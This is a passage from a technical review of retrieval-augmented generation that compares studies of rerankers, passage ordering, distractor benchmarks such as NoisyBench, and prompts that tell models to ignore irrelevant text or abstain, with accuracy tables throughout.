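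They used these measurements to design two ways of ordering real search results. The first puts the highest-ranked passages where the model makes best use of relevant text, which for Qwen-2.5-7B means filling the places in the order 5, 1, 4, 3, 2. The second puts them where distractors do least harm, in the order 3, 2, 4, 1, 5. With five reranked passages, these orders scored 71.7% and 70.8%, compared with 71.0% for a random order. None of the orders differed significantly from random shuffling with any of the four answering models. With ten passages, the only significant difference was for the dense retriever without a reranker, where the first order scored 71.0% and shuffling 68.9%.

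The designed orders fail because relevant and distracting passages both rank near the top. More than 60% of the questions had a hard distractor in the dense retriever's top ten. The best position therefore holds the answer for some questions and a distractor for others, so the gains and losses largely cancel. Achieving the five-point gain from the controlled test would require already knowing which passages were relevant and which were distractors.

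Putting the best passage next to the question is still a sensible default. It did better than putting the best passage first in seven of eight comparisons across four models, each with five and ten reranked passages. The advantage was never more than 2.8 points and was nearly zero for Llama-3.3-70B.

The order of retrieved text may matter more in very long prompts. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) kept the amount of retrieved text fixed and compared an embedding model's order with a reranker's. Reranking improved answers, especially when the prompt was long, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly at lengths of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. But each accuracy figure is based on only eight questions, so one answer changes it by 12.5 points, and the size of any effect is uncertain.

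### How many passages the model receives

A reranker changes the prompt most when few passages fit into it. *Rethinking the Necessity of Adaptive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) shows this on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose answers should cover several interpretations. The scores below measure how many of the expected short answers appear in Mistral-Instruct's response.

| Passages in the prompt | Retriever's order | Reranked | Gain |
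|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.3 | 43.2 | +6.9 |
| 3 | 44.5 | 47.4 | +2.9 |
| 5 | 46.2 | 47.6 | +1.3 |
| 10 | 47.2 | 46.8 | −0.4 |

As the list grows, it includes the relevant passages even without reranking. Three reranked passages did about as well as ten without reranking, so for this model the reranker mainly shortened the prompt. Alpaca-7B, an older and weaker model that handles long lists badly, benefited more. Without reranking, it never scored above 32.8 and fell to 30.0 with ten passages, but it scored 35.0 with three reranked passages.

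Cuconasu and colleagues found the same pattern. With the best passage first, reranking BM25's results raised answer accuracy by 8.1 points when the prompt held five passages and by 5.2 points when it held ten.

Shorter prompts also save time. *RAGMark* (2026) measured systems that used a reranker to cut down the retrieved documents before generation. Scoring ten documents took about 24 milliseconds on a GPU, and the shorter prompt reduced the wait for the first word of the answer by 49% for an 8-billion-parameter model. ROUGE, which measures the overlap in wording between an answer and the reference answer, changed by less than 0.02. A wrong date or name in an otherwise similar sentence barely changes the score, so this result rules out a large loss of quality but does not show that accuracy stayed the same.

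As a reranker is given more candidates, answer accuracy levels off sooner than ranking quality. *EncouRAGe* (2025) tested two rerankers on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets and varied a "reranker ratio" from 1 to 10, apparently the number of candidates per passage kept. In nearly all cases, answers stopped improving at a ratio of about 3, although ranking scores continued to rise. Beyond that ratio, the additional relevant passages were probably for questions that the model already answered correctly or could not answer with any passage.

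### When a reranker lowers accuracy

The clearest loss comes from *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026), which compared a cross-encoder, bge-reranker-base, with GPT-4o-mini as a listwise reranker. The two did equally well in a standard ranking test on MS MARCO, where each raised BM25's nDCG@10 from 0.49 to 0.71 by reordering the top 100 passages.

The researchers then scored answers on a collection they built. It had 100 documents, each made from five unrelated passages, plus a revised version of each in which two passages gave a false answer. They split these PDFs into chunks of up to 1,000 characters. For each of 500 questions, a dense retriever fetched 20 chunks, and GPT-4o-mini answered from the top five.

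| Order of the 20 chunks | Chunk with the answer in the top five | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever | 89.0% | 62.8% |
| Cross-encoder | 76.8% | 54.0% |
| Listwise reranker | 96.0% | 65.6% |

The cross-encoder lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. Accuracy still fell from 65.2% to 58.2% on a collection without the revised versions, so the contradictory documents were not the main cause. Both losses are statistically significant, but the listwise reranker's 2.8-point gain over the dense retriever is not.

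Most of the loss came from a 12-point drop in the hit rate. In the ranking test, the cross-encoder had reranked MS MARCO passages, the usual training material for rerankers, and had started from BM25's much weaker order. Here the dense retriever already found nearly nine answers in ten, so most changes to its top five could only make the results worse. The chunks were also unusual, because many began in one passage and ended in an unrelated one, but this explains only part of the drop. Even when at least 80% of the chunk with the answer was on the question's topic, the cross-encoder put it in the top five for 82.0% of questions, compared with 99.2% for the dense retriever.

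Zahweh and colleagues tested one small collection with one dense retriever, and scored answers by whether they contained the reference string. Their cross-encoder is related to the one that helped Cuconasu and colleagues, but older and smaller. The experiment therefore does not show that cross-encoders generally harm strong retrieval, but it does show that a 21-point gain in nDCG over BM25 does not guarantee a gain over the retriever a developer actually uses.

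The contradictory revisions reduced accuracy more with the cross-encoder than with the dense order. On the 200 questions about altered passages, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 61.0% with the dense order and from 62.5% to 51.0% with the cross-encoder's order. GPT-4o-mini rarely repeated the false answer. With the cross-encoder's chunks, it declined to answer more often, in 42.5% of cases instead of 32.0%.

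Revisions of real documents cause a related problem. Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *When More Documents Hurt RAG*, studied a chatbot that the Wyoming Department of Transportation runs on 1,128 manuals, reports and specifications, some in several editions. They reordered the top 30 passages with bge-reranker-v2-m3, kept ten, and repeated the test on five public collections. Qwen-2.5-7B wrote the answers and judged whether each was correct and whether it was faithful, meaning that the passages supported all its claims. The table gives the change due to reranking, in percentage points.

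| Collection | Correct answers | Faithful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming transport documents | −0.5 | −6.5 |
| Composite-9 (nine public sources) | +4.0 | +8.0 |
| MultiHop-RAG (several steps) | +3.4 | +6.4 |
| FinanceBench (company filings) | +4.2 | +2.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | +0.6 | +2.6 |
| Natural Questions | +2.6 | +2.6 |

The same reranker helped on all five public collections but not on the Wyoming documents. Subedi and colleagues found that the dense retriever already favoured passages from the right section, year and edition, and that the reranker replaced some of them with passages on the right topic but from the wrong year or edition. Reranking also favoured outdated passages in the FRESCO ranking test.

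Reranking also did worse when the system first chose a category of documents and searched only that. The share of correct answers then fell on four of the six collections, by 1.1 to 5.7 percentage points. The individual figures are weak, since the largest fall, on Composite-9, is only two answers out of 35. Reranking presumably did worse here because narrowing the search had already removed some of the off-topic text that a reranker is good at removing.

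Even among systems that answer questions about company filings, the gain from a reranker can depend heavily on how accurate the system was without it. Cheng, Lai and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Financial Report Question-Answering*, added a cross-encoder to a system for questions about companies' annual reports, which often exceed 100 pages. The share of answers that scored 8 or above rose from 33.5% to 49.0%, a gain of 15.5 points, compared with Subedi and colleagues' 4.2 points on FinanceBench. Although the first stage already combined keyword and embedding search, two thirds of the answers scored below 8 without the reranker, so it had much more room to help than it had behind Zahweh and colleagues' retriever.

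A developer can reduce the risk of a mismatch by training the reranker on the collection it will be used on. *EncouRAGe* recommends using a reranker only when it has been trained this way and speed is not the priority. Subedi and colleagues' results suggest this is too strict, since an off-the-shelf reranker helped on most of their collections.

### Questions whose answers the passages only imply

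The experiments above mostly use questions that a single sentence can answer. Mozafari, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Inferential Question Answering*, built a set of 7,401 questions for which no passage states the answer. One question is "Which Spanish-speaking footballer holds the most titles?" Its passages describe a player from Argentina who played for Barcelona and won the World Cup, and the model must infer that he is Lionel Messi. For the test, the researchers removed every question that one of their models could answer without passages.

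The table gives the percentage of exact-match answers for three answering models. MonoT5 is a reranker that works like a cross-encoder.

| Passages | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE retriever | 4.1% | 13.1% | 9.6% |
| BGE retriever, reranked by MonoT5 | 5.0% | 15.3% | 12.4% |
| Perfect retriever, reranked by MonoT5 | 20.3% | 50.4% | 34.3% |
| Perfect retriever and perfect reranker | 40.7% | 90.2% | 62.5% |

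Reranking improved accuracy by one to three points for all three models, but most of the loss in accuracy happened before and after reranking. BGE's top 100 included a passage sufficient to infer the answer for only 30.2% of the questions. Even when the researchers supplied all the relevant passages, Gemma-3-4B answered correctly only about half the time using the ones MonoT5 chose. Each passage combined between one and five clues. The models did best with all five, while the retrievers and rerankers favoured passages with three. A passage can therefore match a question well but be less useful than another on the same subject.

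The last row somewhat overstates what perfect ranking could achieve. The researchers tried every relevant passage for a question, up to 325 of them, and counted the question as answered if any passage led to the right answer, so some of these successes are luck. Further training of MonoT5 on these questions did not help either. When applied after BGE, the further-trained version gave Gemma-3-4B an accuracy of 13.9%, compared with 15.3% for the original.

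When a question requires several facts, the second passage may look irrelevant until the model has read the first. *A Reproducibility Study of Metacognitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) added rerankers to MetaRAG, a system in which the model criticises its own reasoning and searches again when needed. Reranking generally improved its answers on two sets of such questions, but the gain depended on the reranker and was larger with Llama 3.3 than with the older GPT-3.5. The study suggests that the answering model must be able to connect the facts the reranker supplies. Among the rerankers that score one passage at a time, BGE, which was trained on a broader mix of datasets, improved the answers most.

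The effect of reranking also depends on the form of the source text. Neither reranker in *EncouRAGe* notably improved results on FeTaQA, a dataset based on tables. In *Optimizing RAG Pipelines for Arabic* (2025), reranking helped more with books and reading-comprehension texts than with highly structured encyclopedia articles, where its effect was marginal. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations* (2025) tested a language model as a reranker on multiple-choice questions about technical rules. Accuracy rose by about one point, but the system took about 1.5 times as long, so the developers leave the reranker off by default.

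### What the scores leave out

Many comparisons do not check whether answers are correct. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five search methods on 250 questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset. The reranking method fetched 30 passages, reordered them with a small cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO and kept ten. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and graded them on four measures.

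| Measure | Dense retriever | Reranked |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual precision (are the passages relevant?) | 0.809 | 0.852 |
| Contextual recall (do they hold all the evidence needed?) | 0.887 | 0.852 |
| Faithfulness (do they support the answer?) | 0.897 | 0.902 |
| Answer relevancy (does the answer address the question?) | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| Average | 0.822 | 0.827 |

Bal and Puhan report that the reranker was the best of the five methods, but it led the dense retriever by 0.005, and the 95% intervals overlap for all four measures. Both methods answered the same 250 questions, so comparing them question by question would have been a more sensitive test. The reranker's loss in recall cancels most of its gain in precision, and the two answer measures barely changed. The lost recall could matter, because 99.2% of the questions in the dataset draw on more than one passage. A reranker that scores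 each passage separately may fill the ten places with passages that repeat the same evidence.

None of the four measures compares the answer with the reference. A faithful answer can be wrong if the passage is outdated or answers a slightly different question. A model that answers without passages has nothing to contradict, and in Bal and Puhan's test such a model had the highest faithfulness score, 0.978. Faithfulness and correctness can also move in opposite directions. In Subedi and colleagues' search within a single category, reranking raised faithfulness on Composite-9 by 11.4 points, while correct answers fell by 5.7.

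The way a model gives its answer can also distort the score. Du compared the probabilities each model assigned to the labels for true and false, and also had the models write out their answers. Mistral-7B's written answer failed to match its more probable label in up to 79% of cases, often because the answer was not a valid label. Du therefore limits the conclusions to the forced choice between labels. Changing the labels or their order did not cause a statistically clear reversal of the comparison between BM25 and the reranker in any setting, but most settings were too uncertain to rule one out.

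A single question can determine the result of a very small test. Maharjan and Yadav (2026), in *Chunking, Retrieval, and Re-ranking*, asked ten questions about US public health policy documents. They report that a cross-encoder raised average faithfulness from 0.62 to 0.80 and average relevance from 0.70 to 0.80. However, averaging their scores for the individual questions gives a faithfulness of only 0.70 with the reranker, and a relevance of 0.80 with or without it, so two of the published averages appear to have been swapped. Three of the ten answers became less faithful with reranking. The remaining gain in average faithfulness comes entirely from one question about reporting infectious diseases, on which the system without a reranker scored zero. Without that question, both systems average 0.69.

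## Experiments that tell the model to ignore irrelevant text

Relevance instructions first looked promising in a study of school arithmetic. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted one irrelevant sentence into each of 100 word problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the model has to work out how old Jessica is now. The added sentence compares the ages of Claire's father and Jessica twenty years ago, which doesn't change the answer of 24.

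### Arithmetic with one irrelevant sentence

Shi and colleagues varied the topic of the added sentence, the people it mentioned and the size of its numbers, which produced 58,052 variants of the 100 problems. They tested 4,000 of these on two OpenAI models, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. For several prompting methods, they compared the usual prompt with one that included the sentence "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

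| Way of prompting | Original problems | With an irrelevant sentence | With the instruction as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, one worked example with reasoning steps | 95.0% | 72.4% | 77.8% |
| code-davinci-002, splitting the problem into sub-questions | 94.0% | 77.5% | 80.6% |
| code-davinci-002, writing a short program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 56.7% |
| code-davinci-002, no worked example | 44.0% | 29.0% | 30.5% |
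| text-davinci-003, one worked example with reasoning steps | 80.0% | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| text-davinci-003, splitting the problem into sub-questions | 81.0% | 76.3% | 76.7% |

The instruction helped in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 5.4 points, but it recovered at most a quarter of the loss. The prompt also contained a general sentence about solving maths problems. That sentence alone made no significant difference, so the gain came from the permission to ignore irrelevant text. The instruction did little harm on ordinary problems. With one worked example, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 58.8% on a larger sample of GSM8K and rose from 77.6% to 78.7% on another arithmetic test.

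The drop in scores is somewhat inflated. Shi and colleagues chose 100 problems that at least one of their methods could solve, so almost any change to the text would have lowered the scores. This selection doesn't affect the comparison between prompts with and without the instruction.

Adding an irrelevant sentence to the worked example, to show the model how to ignore it, raised accuracy from 72.4% to 76.8%, about as much as the instruction did. Sampling 20 answers and taking the most common one raised it to 88.1%, but took 20 times the computation.

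The added sentences also did more harm when they were on the problem's topic. With one worked example and no instruction to ignore irrelevant text, code-davinci-002 solved 63.1% of the problems with an on-topic sentence and 80.7% of those with an off-topic one.

Retrieved text differs from the irrelevant sentences added to arithmetic problems in ways that make the instruction less likely to work. The arithmetic problem always contains everything the model needs, so the model never has to decide whether to answer. The irrelevant part is one line, whereas a retrieval prompt may hold many pages. Most importantly, nothing in the added sentence looks like an answer to the question. The sentence about Claire's father gives the model an extra number to misuse but doesn't state an age for Jessica, whereas a passage about the wrong broadcast of *One Piece* states a date that the model could mistake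 for the answer.

Shi and colleagues also tested the instruction on more realistic text, using the American football questions from DROP, a reading test whose long passages naturally contain irrelevant detail. A question might ask for the combined length of the shortest touchdown run and the longest touchdown pass. The instruction raised accuracy in all four combinations of two models and two prompting methods, but only by 1.0 to 2.6 points. Every passage still contained the answer.

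### NoisyBench and its long distractors

The most extensive test of remedies is NoisyBench, which Lee, Jo and colleagues built from 11 existing datasets (*Lost in the Noise*, 2026). Three test question answering from retrieved text (SealQA, MultihopRAG and Musique), three test reasoning, three test alignment (including BBQ, a test of social bias), and two test customer-service tasks that require tools. Each of the 2,766 questions appears in four settings: without distractors, after random documents, after an unrelated chat history, and after hard negatives, which are texts that look relevant to the question but shouldn't help answer it. Most of the distractors are longer than 12,000 tokens.

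The researchers tested seven reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. They scored most datasets by the chance that at least one of several attempts is right, which is more lenient than ordinary accuracy. Each model gets eight attempts per question unless the dataset specifies another number. The table shows results for MultihopRAG, whose questions need facts from several news articles.

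| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Unrelated chat | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 65.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 | 28.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0 | 74.0 | 71.3 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 70.0 | 41.0 | 65.3 | 63.3 |

On MultihopRAG, hard negatives lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 84 to 33, but lowered gpt-oss-120b's by fewer than five points. On SealQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro lost only 1.6 points. The size of the fall on MultihopRAG may also depend on details of the set-up. Lee and colleagues report a score of 28.0 for Qwen3-30B-A3B with hard negatives in their main test, but a baseline of 61.0 for the same version of the model on the same dataset in their test of remedies. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Gemini-2.5-Pro's result on MultihopRAG shows that a strong reasoning model can fail badly on this kind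 of text, but it is a poor estimate of how much a typical model's score falls.

Lee and colleagues instructed Gemini-2.5-Pro to write hard negatives for the tasks that had none. Their prompt forbade any information that would make a different answer correct, and an automatic check removed 2.7% of the samples. However, the prompts for that check describe a distractor as an "incorrect option" and require it to be factually false. In one published example from BBQ, the question asks which of two parents strictly obeys their husband, and the right answer is that there is not enough information. The model's reasoning mentions a supplied story in which one parent, Noor, accepts her husband's view, and it answers "Noor". Part of the loss on BBQ may therefore come from the model following distractors that support a false answer.

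The three retrieval datasets avoid this problem because they come with their own hard negatives, but those passages can also contain competing answers. For a question about who has won the Grammy for album of the year most often, the text opens with a forum post that names Taylor Swift, with four wins, and a later passage credits the engineer Serban Ghenea with five. A model has to weigh these claims against each other, and telling it that it may ignore irrelevant text doesn't help it do that.

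### What the remedies in NoisyBench achieved

Lee and colleagues tested prompting, further training and three methods that rewrite the prompt automatically. For prompting, they used a template called Corpus-in-Context, which tells the model to find the relevant documents in a long prompt and reason over them. This template is more elaborate than a sentence telling the model to ignore irrelevant documents.

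They conclude that prompting rarely helps and often hurts. For Qwen3-4B, it changed the average score by −2.7% with random documents, −6.2% with unrelated chat and +2.0% with hard negatives. These averages cover all 11 datasets, and they are harmonic means:

harmonic mean = 11 / (1/s1 + 1/s2 + … + 1/s11)

Here s1 to s11 are the scores on the 11 datasets. A score near zero makes its term in the sum very large, so the weakest dataset can determine the result. With hard negatives, prompting raised the average of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 6.3 to 14.4, which the paper lists as a gain of 128%. Almost all of the gain came from the retail customer-service task, where the score rose from 0.8 to 3.5. That change alone would have raised the average to 14.1. On the three retrieval datasets, the same prompt lowered the model's ordinary average from 18.4 to 17.1.

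For question answering, the ordinary mean score across the three retrieval datasets is a better guide. The table shows this mean, calculated from the published scores with hard negatives.

| Model | No remedy | Prompting | Training on example answers | Reward for a right answer | Reward for a right answer and for finding the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5 | 27.7 | 18.4 | 27.4 | 29.7 |
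| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 18.4 | 17.1 | 16.5 | 36.1 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.3 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 51.4 | 53.2 |

Prompting did better here than the paper's overall conclusion suggests. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it added 4.4 points, almost as much as the best training method. With random documents and unrelated chat, it raised the two Qwen models' retrieval averages by 0.7 to 2.6 points but lowered the DeepSeek model's by 1.1 and 6.7 points. The effect depends on the model, and without confidence intervals, the smaller changes could be due to chance.

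In one published failure of such a prompt, a BBQ question mentions wealthy and poor people and asks who is incompetent. The correct answer is that this is not known. The prompt also contained random documents. The model went through them one by one, found a book that accuses a public figure of incompetence, and concluded that the answer was "poor people". Telling a model to look for relevant text can encourage it to treat some text as relevant even when none is.

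Training on example answers lowered the retrieval averages of all three models with hard negatives. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of existing abilities during further training. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and is rewarded for good ones, mostly worked better. Their method adds a reward when the model copies or paraphrases the useful part of the input before answering, as judged by another model. This method beat the plain reward for a correct answer on the harmonic averages in every setting, but the plain reward did better on the retrieval datasets for the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

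Lee and colleagues group the three automatic methods as context engineering. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the instructions, Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps notes from earlier questions, and ACE builds up a set of guidelines. Gemini 3, which is stronger than the three models that received the results, did the rewriting. None of the methods clearly improved performance. Sometimes they removed only part of the noise, and sometimes they removed information that the task needed. Better-worded instructions may therefore help little on these tasks, although the test doesn't separate the retrieval datasets from the others.

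Longer reasoning did not make up for the distractors either. Lee and colleagues generated five answers to each question and compared the accuracy of the shorter and longer ones. Without distractors, answers with longer reasoning were more accurate on Musique and the retail task, but with hard negatives they were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model. Models also wrote more and were less accurate as the distractor became more similar to the question, while the distractor's length had little effect on how much they wrote.

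The comparison is between answers to the same question, so differences in question difficulty can't explain this pattern. Confusion might, since a model that has begun to follow a misleading passage may reason for longer. The result therefore doesn't show that stopping a model earlier would make it more accurate, but it is evidence against the idea that a model given more time to think will recognise irrelevant text by itself.

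### Prompt wording and the apparent benefit of random text

Small changes to a prompt can alter results more than any relevance instruction has. The clearest case began with *The Power of Noise*, a 2024 paper also led by Cuconasu, which reported that adding random passages to the prompt could improve answers by up to about 35%. If that were generally true, removing irrelevant text would sometimes be a mistake. *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments and then changed the conditions.

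The repeat experiment used two of the original models, Llama 2 and MPT, each with 7 billion parameters, on Natural Questions. The original set-up limited output to 15 tokens and told the models to extract an answer of at most five tokens from one of the documents, or to reply "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer. The researchers passed this text to the models without the special formatting that marks a user's message, although the version of Llama 2 was trained for conversation.

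Mazuryk and colleagues found the same effect under these conditions. With the gold passage next to the question, Llama 2 answered 56.5% of questions correctly. Adding one random passage lowered this to 48.8%, but adding 14 raised it to 58.7%. MPT's accuracy rose from 18.1% to 26.8% with six random passages. The gain depended on the type of text added and its position. With 14 distracting passages instead of random ones, Llama 2's accuracy fell to 41.4%. With the gold passage furthest from the question, adding 14 random passages lowered it to 35.5%.

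Another, more realistic experiment used four passages from a search instead of guaranteeing a gold passage. Adding 15 random passages raised Llama 2's accuracy from 18.7% to 26.1% with a dense retriever and from 20.6% to 29.5% with BM25. Taken at face value, these gains are as large as many that rerankers achieve.

Mazuryk and colleagues then added newer models and tested the original prompt alongside two new wordings. The first new wording still told the model to extract the answer from a document, but dropped the five-token limit and the option of replying "NO-RES". The second asked for a short and concise answer based on the context and included the instruction "Respond 'Unsure about answer' if not sure about the answer." For the new wordings, they used each model's proper message format and allowed 100 tokens of output. The table gives accuracy with the gold passage alone and with 14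 random passages in front of it.

| Model | Original wording, 15 tokens | Extract the answer, no refusal option | Short answer, with a refusal option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.9% → 61.0% | 81.3% → 78.9% | 77.3% → 72.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6% → 67.9% | 87.0% → 85.1% | 80.2% → 79.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 75.9% → 72.4% | 85.7% → 84.4% | 82.5% → 81.8% |
| Falcon3 7B | 71.3% → 68.6% | 85.7% → 83.2% | 78.6% → 77.3% |
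| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6% → 52.3% | 87.1% → 86.8% | 76.1% → 78.4% |

With the extraction wording, random passages lowered every model's accuracy slightly. With the last wording, only Qwen2.5 gained, by about two points. Llama 3's large gain under the original wording came from faulty output. Given the gold passage alone, it replied to 73.6% of the questions with placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by a note about the five-token limit. It did this less often when the prompt was longer, so random passages appeared to help.

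Mazuryk and colleagues traced other errors to the 15-token limit on replies. When Llama 2 was prompted in its proper message format, it began its replies with an introduction and ran out of tokens before reaching the answer. Its accuracy fell to 9.1% with the gold passage alone, and raising the limit to 100 tokens brought accuracy back up to 54.7%. The models' numerical precision, which the researchers had suspected at first, made no important difference.

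Adding a relevance instruction can change the length and form of the answer as well as how the model treats irrelevant text. Accuracy differed by 3.2 to 10.9 points between the two new wordings even when the prompt contained only a gold passage and no irrelevant text. Most of the gains and losses that researchers have attributed to relevance instructions are no larger than this. To isolate an instruction's effect on how the model treats irrelevant text, they would also need to test it on prompts without any, as Shi and colleagues did with ordinary arithmetic problems.

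### Tests with ordinary search results

Planted distractors can make models look more fragile than they are with ordinary search results. Siye Wu and co-authors (2024) constructed misleading passages for *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?* and found that passages closely related to the question distracted models most. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that such constructed texts differ from what a search of Wikipedia or a news archive returns. They took 500 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and ASQA and gave 11 models the top 5 to 100 passages from BM25 or a dense retriever, in three orders.

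Cao and colleagues compare retrieval with no retrieval mainly by the no-degradation rate, the share of cases in which the answer with passages is at least as good as the answer without them. All 11 models scored above 80% on this and on two similar measures of the effects of adding passages and changing their order. GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. For most of the models, average accuracy rose with the number of passages, so Cao and colleagues advise developers not to worry much about choosing the right number.

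The no-degradation rate understates the harm from passages because it counts a question as a success when the model gets it wrong both with and without them. If a model can answer half of the questions without passages and its rate is 90%, the passages made it get wrong one in five of the questions it could answer without them. Larger models know more, so passages can make more of their answers wrong, and Cao and colleagues found that Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version was less robust than the 8-billion one.

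Mistral-Large did worse with passages on about 14% of the questions, and its overall accuracy was lower with retrieval than without. If each model had kept every answer that it got right without passages, accuracy would have risen by about 12 points for both Mistral-Large and o3-mini. This is roughly the most that a fallback instruction could add in this test, because the estimate uses the correct answers to pick the better of each model's two responses.

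Cao and colleagues tried two ways of prompting to recover some of this. Both take two steps:

- In "OwnKnow", the model first answers without any passages. The second prompt contains that draft along with the passages, and the model may revise it.
- In "S2A", the model first picks out the relevant passages. The second prompt contains only those.

OwnKnow made the models more robust but seemed to limit the best accuracy they could reach. A fallback instruction is likely to have this trade-off, because a model that keeps its own answer is harder to mislead but also harder to correct. With Pandey's one-sentence fallback instruction, which was used without a draft answer, the model answered one more question correctly out of 200.

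S2A did not improve robustness. It goes further than a relevance instruction because the answering step never receives the rejected passages. In effect, it is a listwise reranker that uses the answering model. Similar methods had worked on artificially noisy inputs, but Cao and colleagues suspect that real search results contain harder distractors, which the model can't tell from relevant passages. That would fit the correlated errors Amiraz and colleagues describe.

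The ordinary prompt in this benchmark already left the model free to disregard the retrieved documents, because it described them as ones that "might be useful". The two alternatives might have helped more against a stricter baseline, such as an order to answer from the passages.

The three question sets also ask mostly for short factual answers. A later version of the benchmark includes WixQA, whose questions call for longer explanations. On WixQA, using more passages scored at least as well as using any smaller number in only about 47% of cases. This figure somewhat exaggerates the instability, because WixQA answers receive graded scores and even a tiny dip counts as a failure.

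### Asking first whether the answer is there

Some prompts make the model decide whether the passages contain the answer before it gives one. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) tested such a prompt on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model had to write up to 200 words of reasoning, name the source page and then either answer or state that the answer was not in the context. BM25 ranked whole Wikipedia pages, and the standard version put the top 50, 100 or 200 in a single prompt. The iterative version gave the model a smaller window of pages at a time and stopped once it found an answer.

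| Pages in the prompt | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 55.9% | 82.9% | 50.2% |
| Top 100 | 57.2% | 83.9% | 51.8% |
| Top 200 | 56.9% | 83.1% | 51.1% |
| Iterative, 65 to 77 pages on average | 57.8% | 83.9% | 52.0% |

Iterative prompting matched the accuracy of the best fixed number of pages or beat it by up to 0.6 points, and used about a quarter to a third fewer pages than the top 100. The accuracy gain is negligible, so the main benefit is using fewer pages.

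The method works only if the model recognises when a window doesn't contain the answer. When the researchers gave it only such windows, it produced an answer anyway 54.3% of the time, even though the prompt was designed to make it check first. This rate is the equivalent of the distracting effect for a whole window of pages. Adding up to eight worked examples, half of which showed the model declining, did not significantly improve either refusals or accuracy.

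Some of these answers may have been right. The researchers labelled a window as lacking the answer if it contained no page that the dataset marks as relevant, but a window of dozens of full Wikipedia pages may state the same fact elsewhere. Even so, the figure is close to the 50% of questions with insufficient context that the same model answered in Joren and colleagues' test. In that test, the model judged sufficiency well when that was its only task. It did not do so here, where it had to give the judgement and the answer in a single reply, but the windows were also much longer.

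The order of the windows greatly affected accuracy. With windows of 60 pages and the best-ranked pages first, an average of fewer than 0.5 windows without the answer came before the first one with it. In reverse order, the average was 3.8, and accuracy was considerably lower. If a model wrongly gives an answer for 54.3% of windows that lack the answer, and its errors are independent, it gets past four of them only about 4% of the time. An abstention instruction therefore depends heavily on good ranking when the model searches through pages in sequence.

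### The cost of permission to refuse

An abstention instruction can also make a model decline to answer when the answer is in the prompt. Mazuryk and colleagues' tests of different wordings give an idea of how often this happens, because every prompt contained the gold passage, so any refusal was an error.

With the original wording, the proper message format and 100 tokens of output, Llama 2 answered 54.7% of the questions correctly from the gold passage alone. More than half of its wrong replies (about 23% of all replies) contained "NO-RES". Removing both the refusal option and the five-token limit from the instruction raised its accuracy to 81.3% and Llama 3's from 77.7% to 87.0%.

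The two changes were made together, so the full gain can't be attributed to the refusal option. Some of Llama 2's replies contained both "NO-RES" and a wrong answer. The comparison between the two new wordings has a similar weakness. The wording with a refusal option scored 3.2 to 10.9 points lower, but it also asked for a short answer, and the scoring favoured longer replies because it counted any reply that contained the reference answer.

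In Joren and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined answerable questions much more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Adding an abstention instruction may lose more correct answers with a model that already tends to decline than with one that answers almost everything. The second kind of model has more false answers to prevent, but it may not follow the instruction.

Mazuryk and colleagues' tests of the wordings could measure only their drawbacks, since every prompt contained the answer. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* measured failures to refuse in a separate test with windows that lacked the answer. A full assessment needs questions with and without the answer in the prompt, in realistic proportions, and separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and refusals. Trappolini and colleagues kept such counts but used one fixed instruction, so their results show the effect of the passages,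 not of the wording.

### Using both defences together

In principle, the gain from combining a reranker with an instruction can be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate gains, depending on what the instruction does. The table uses the invented figures from the earlier example, in which the retriever finds a relevant passage for 60% of questions and the reranker raises this to 70%.

| Instruction | a1 | a0 | Accuracy without reranker | Accuracy with reranker | Gain from reranker |
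|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.30 | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| Ignore irrelevant text, perfectly effective | 0.85 | 0.35 | 65% | 70% | 5 points |
| Abstain, always obeyed when no passage helps | 0.80 | 0 | 48% | 56% | 8 points |
| Abstain, but also refuse some answerable questions | 0.70 | 0 | 42% | 49% | 7 points |

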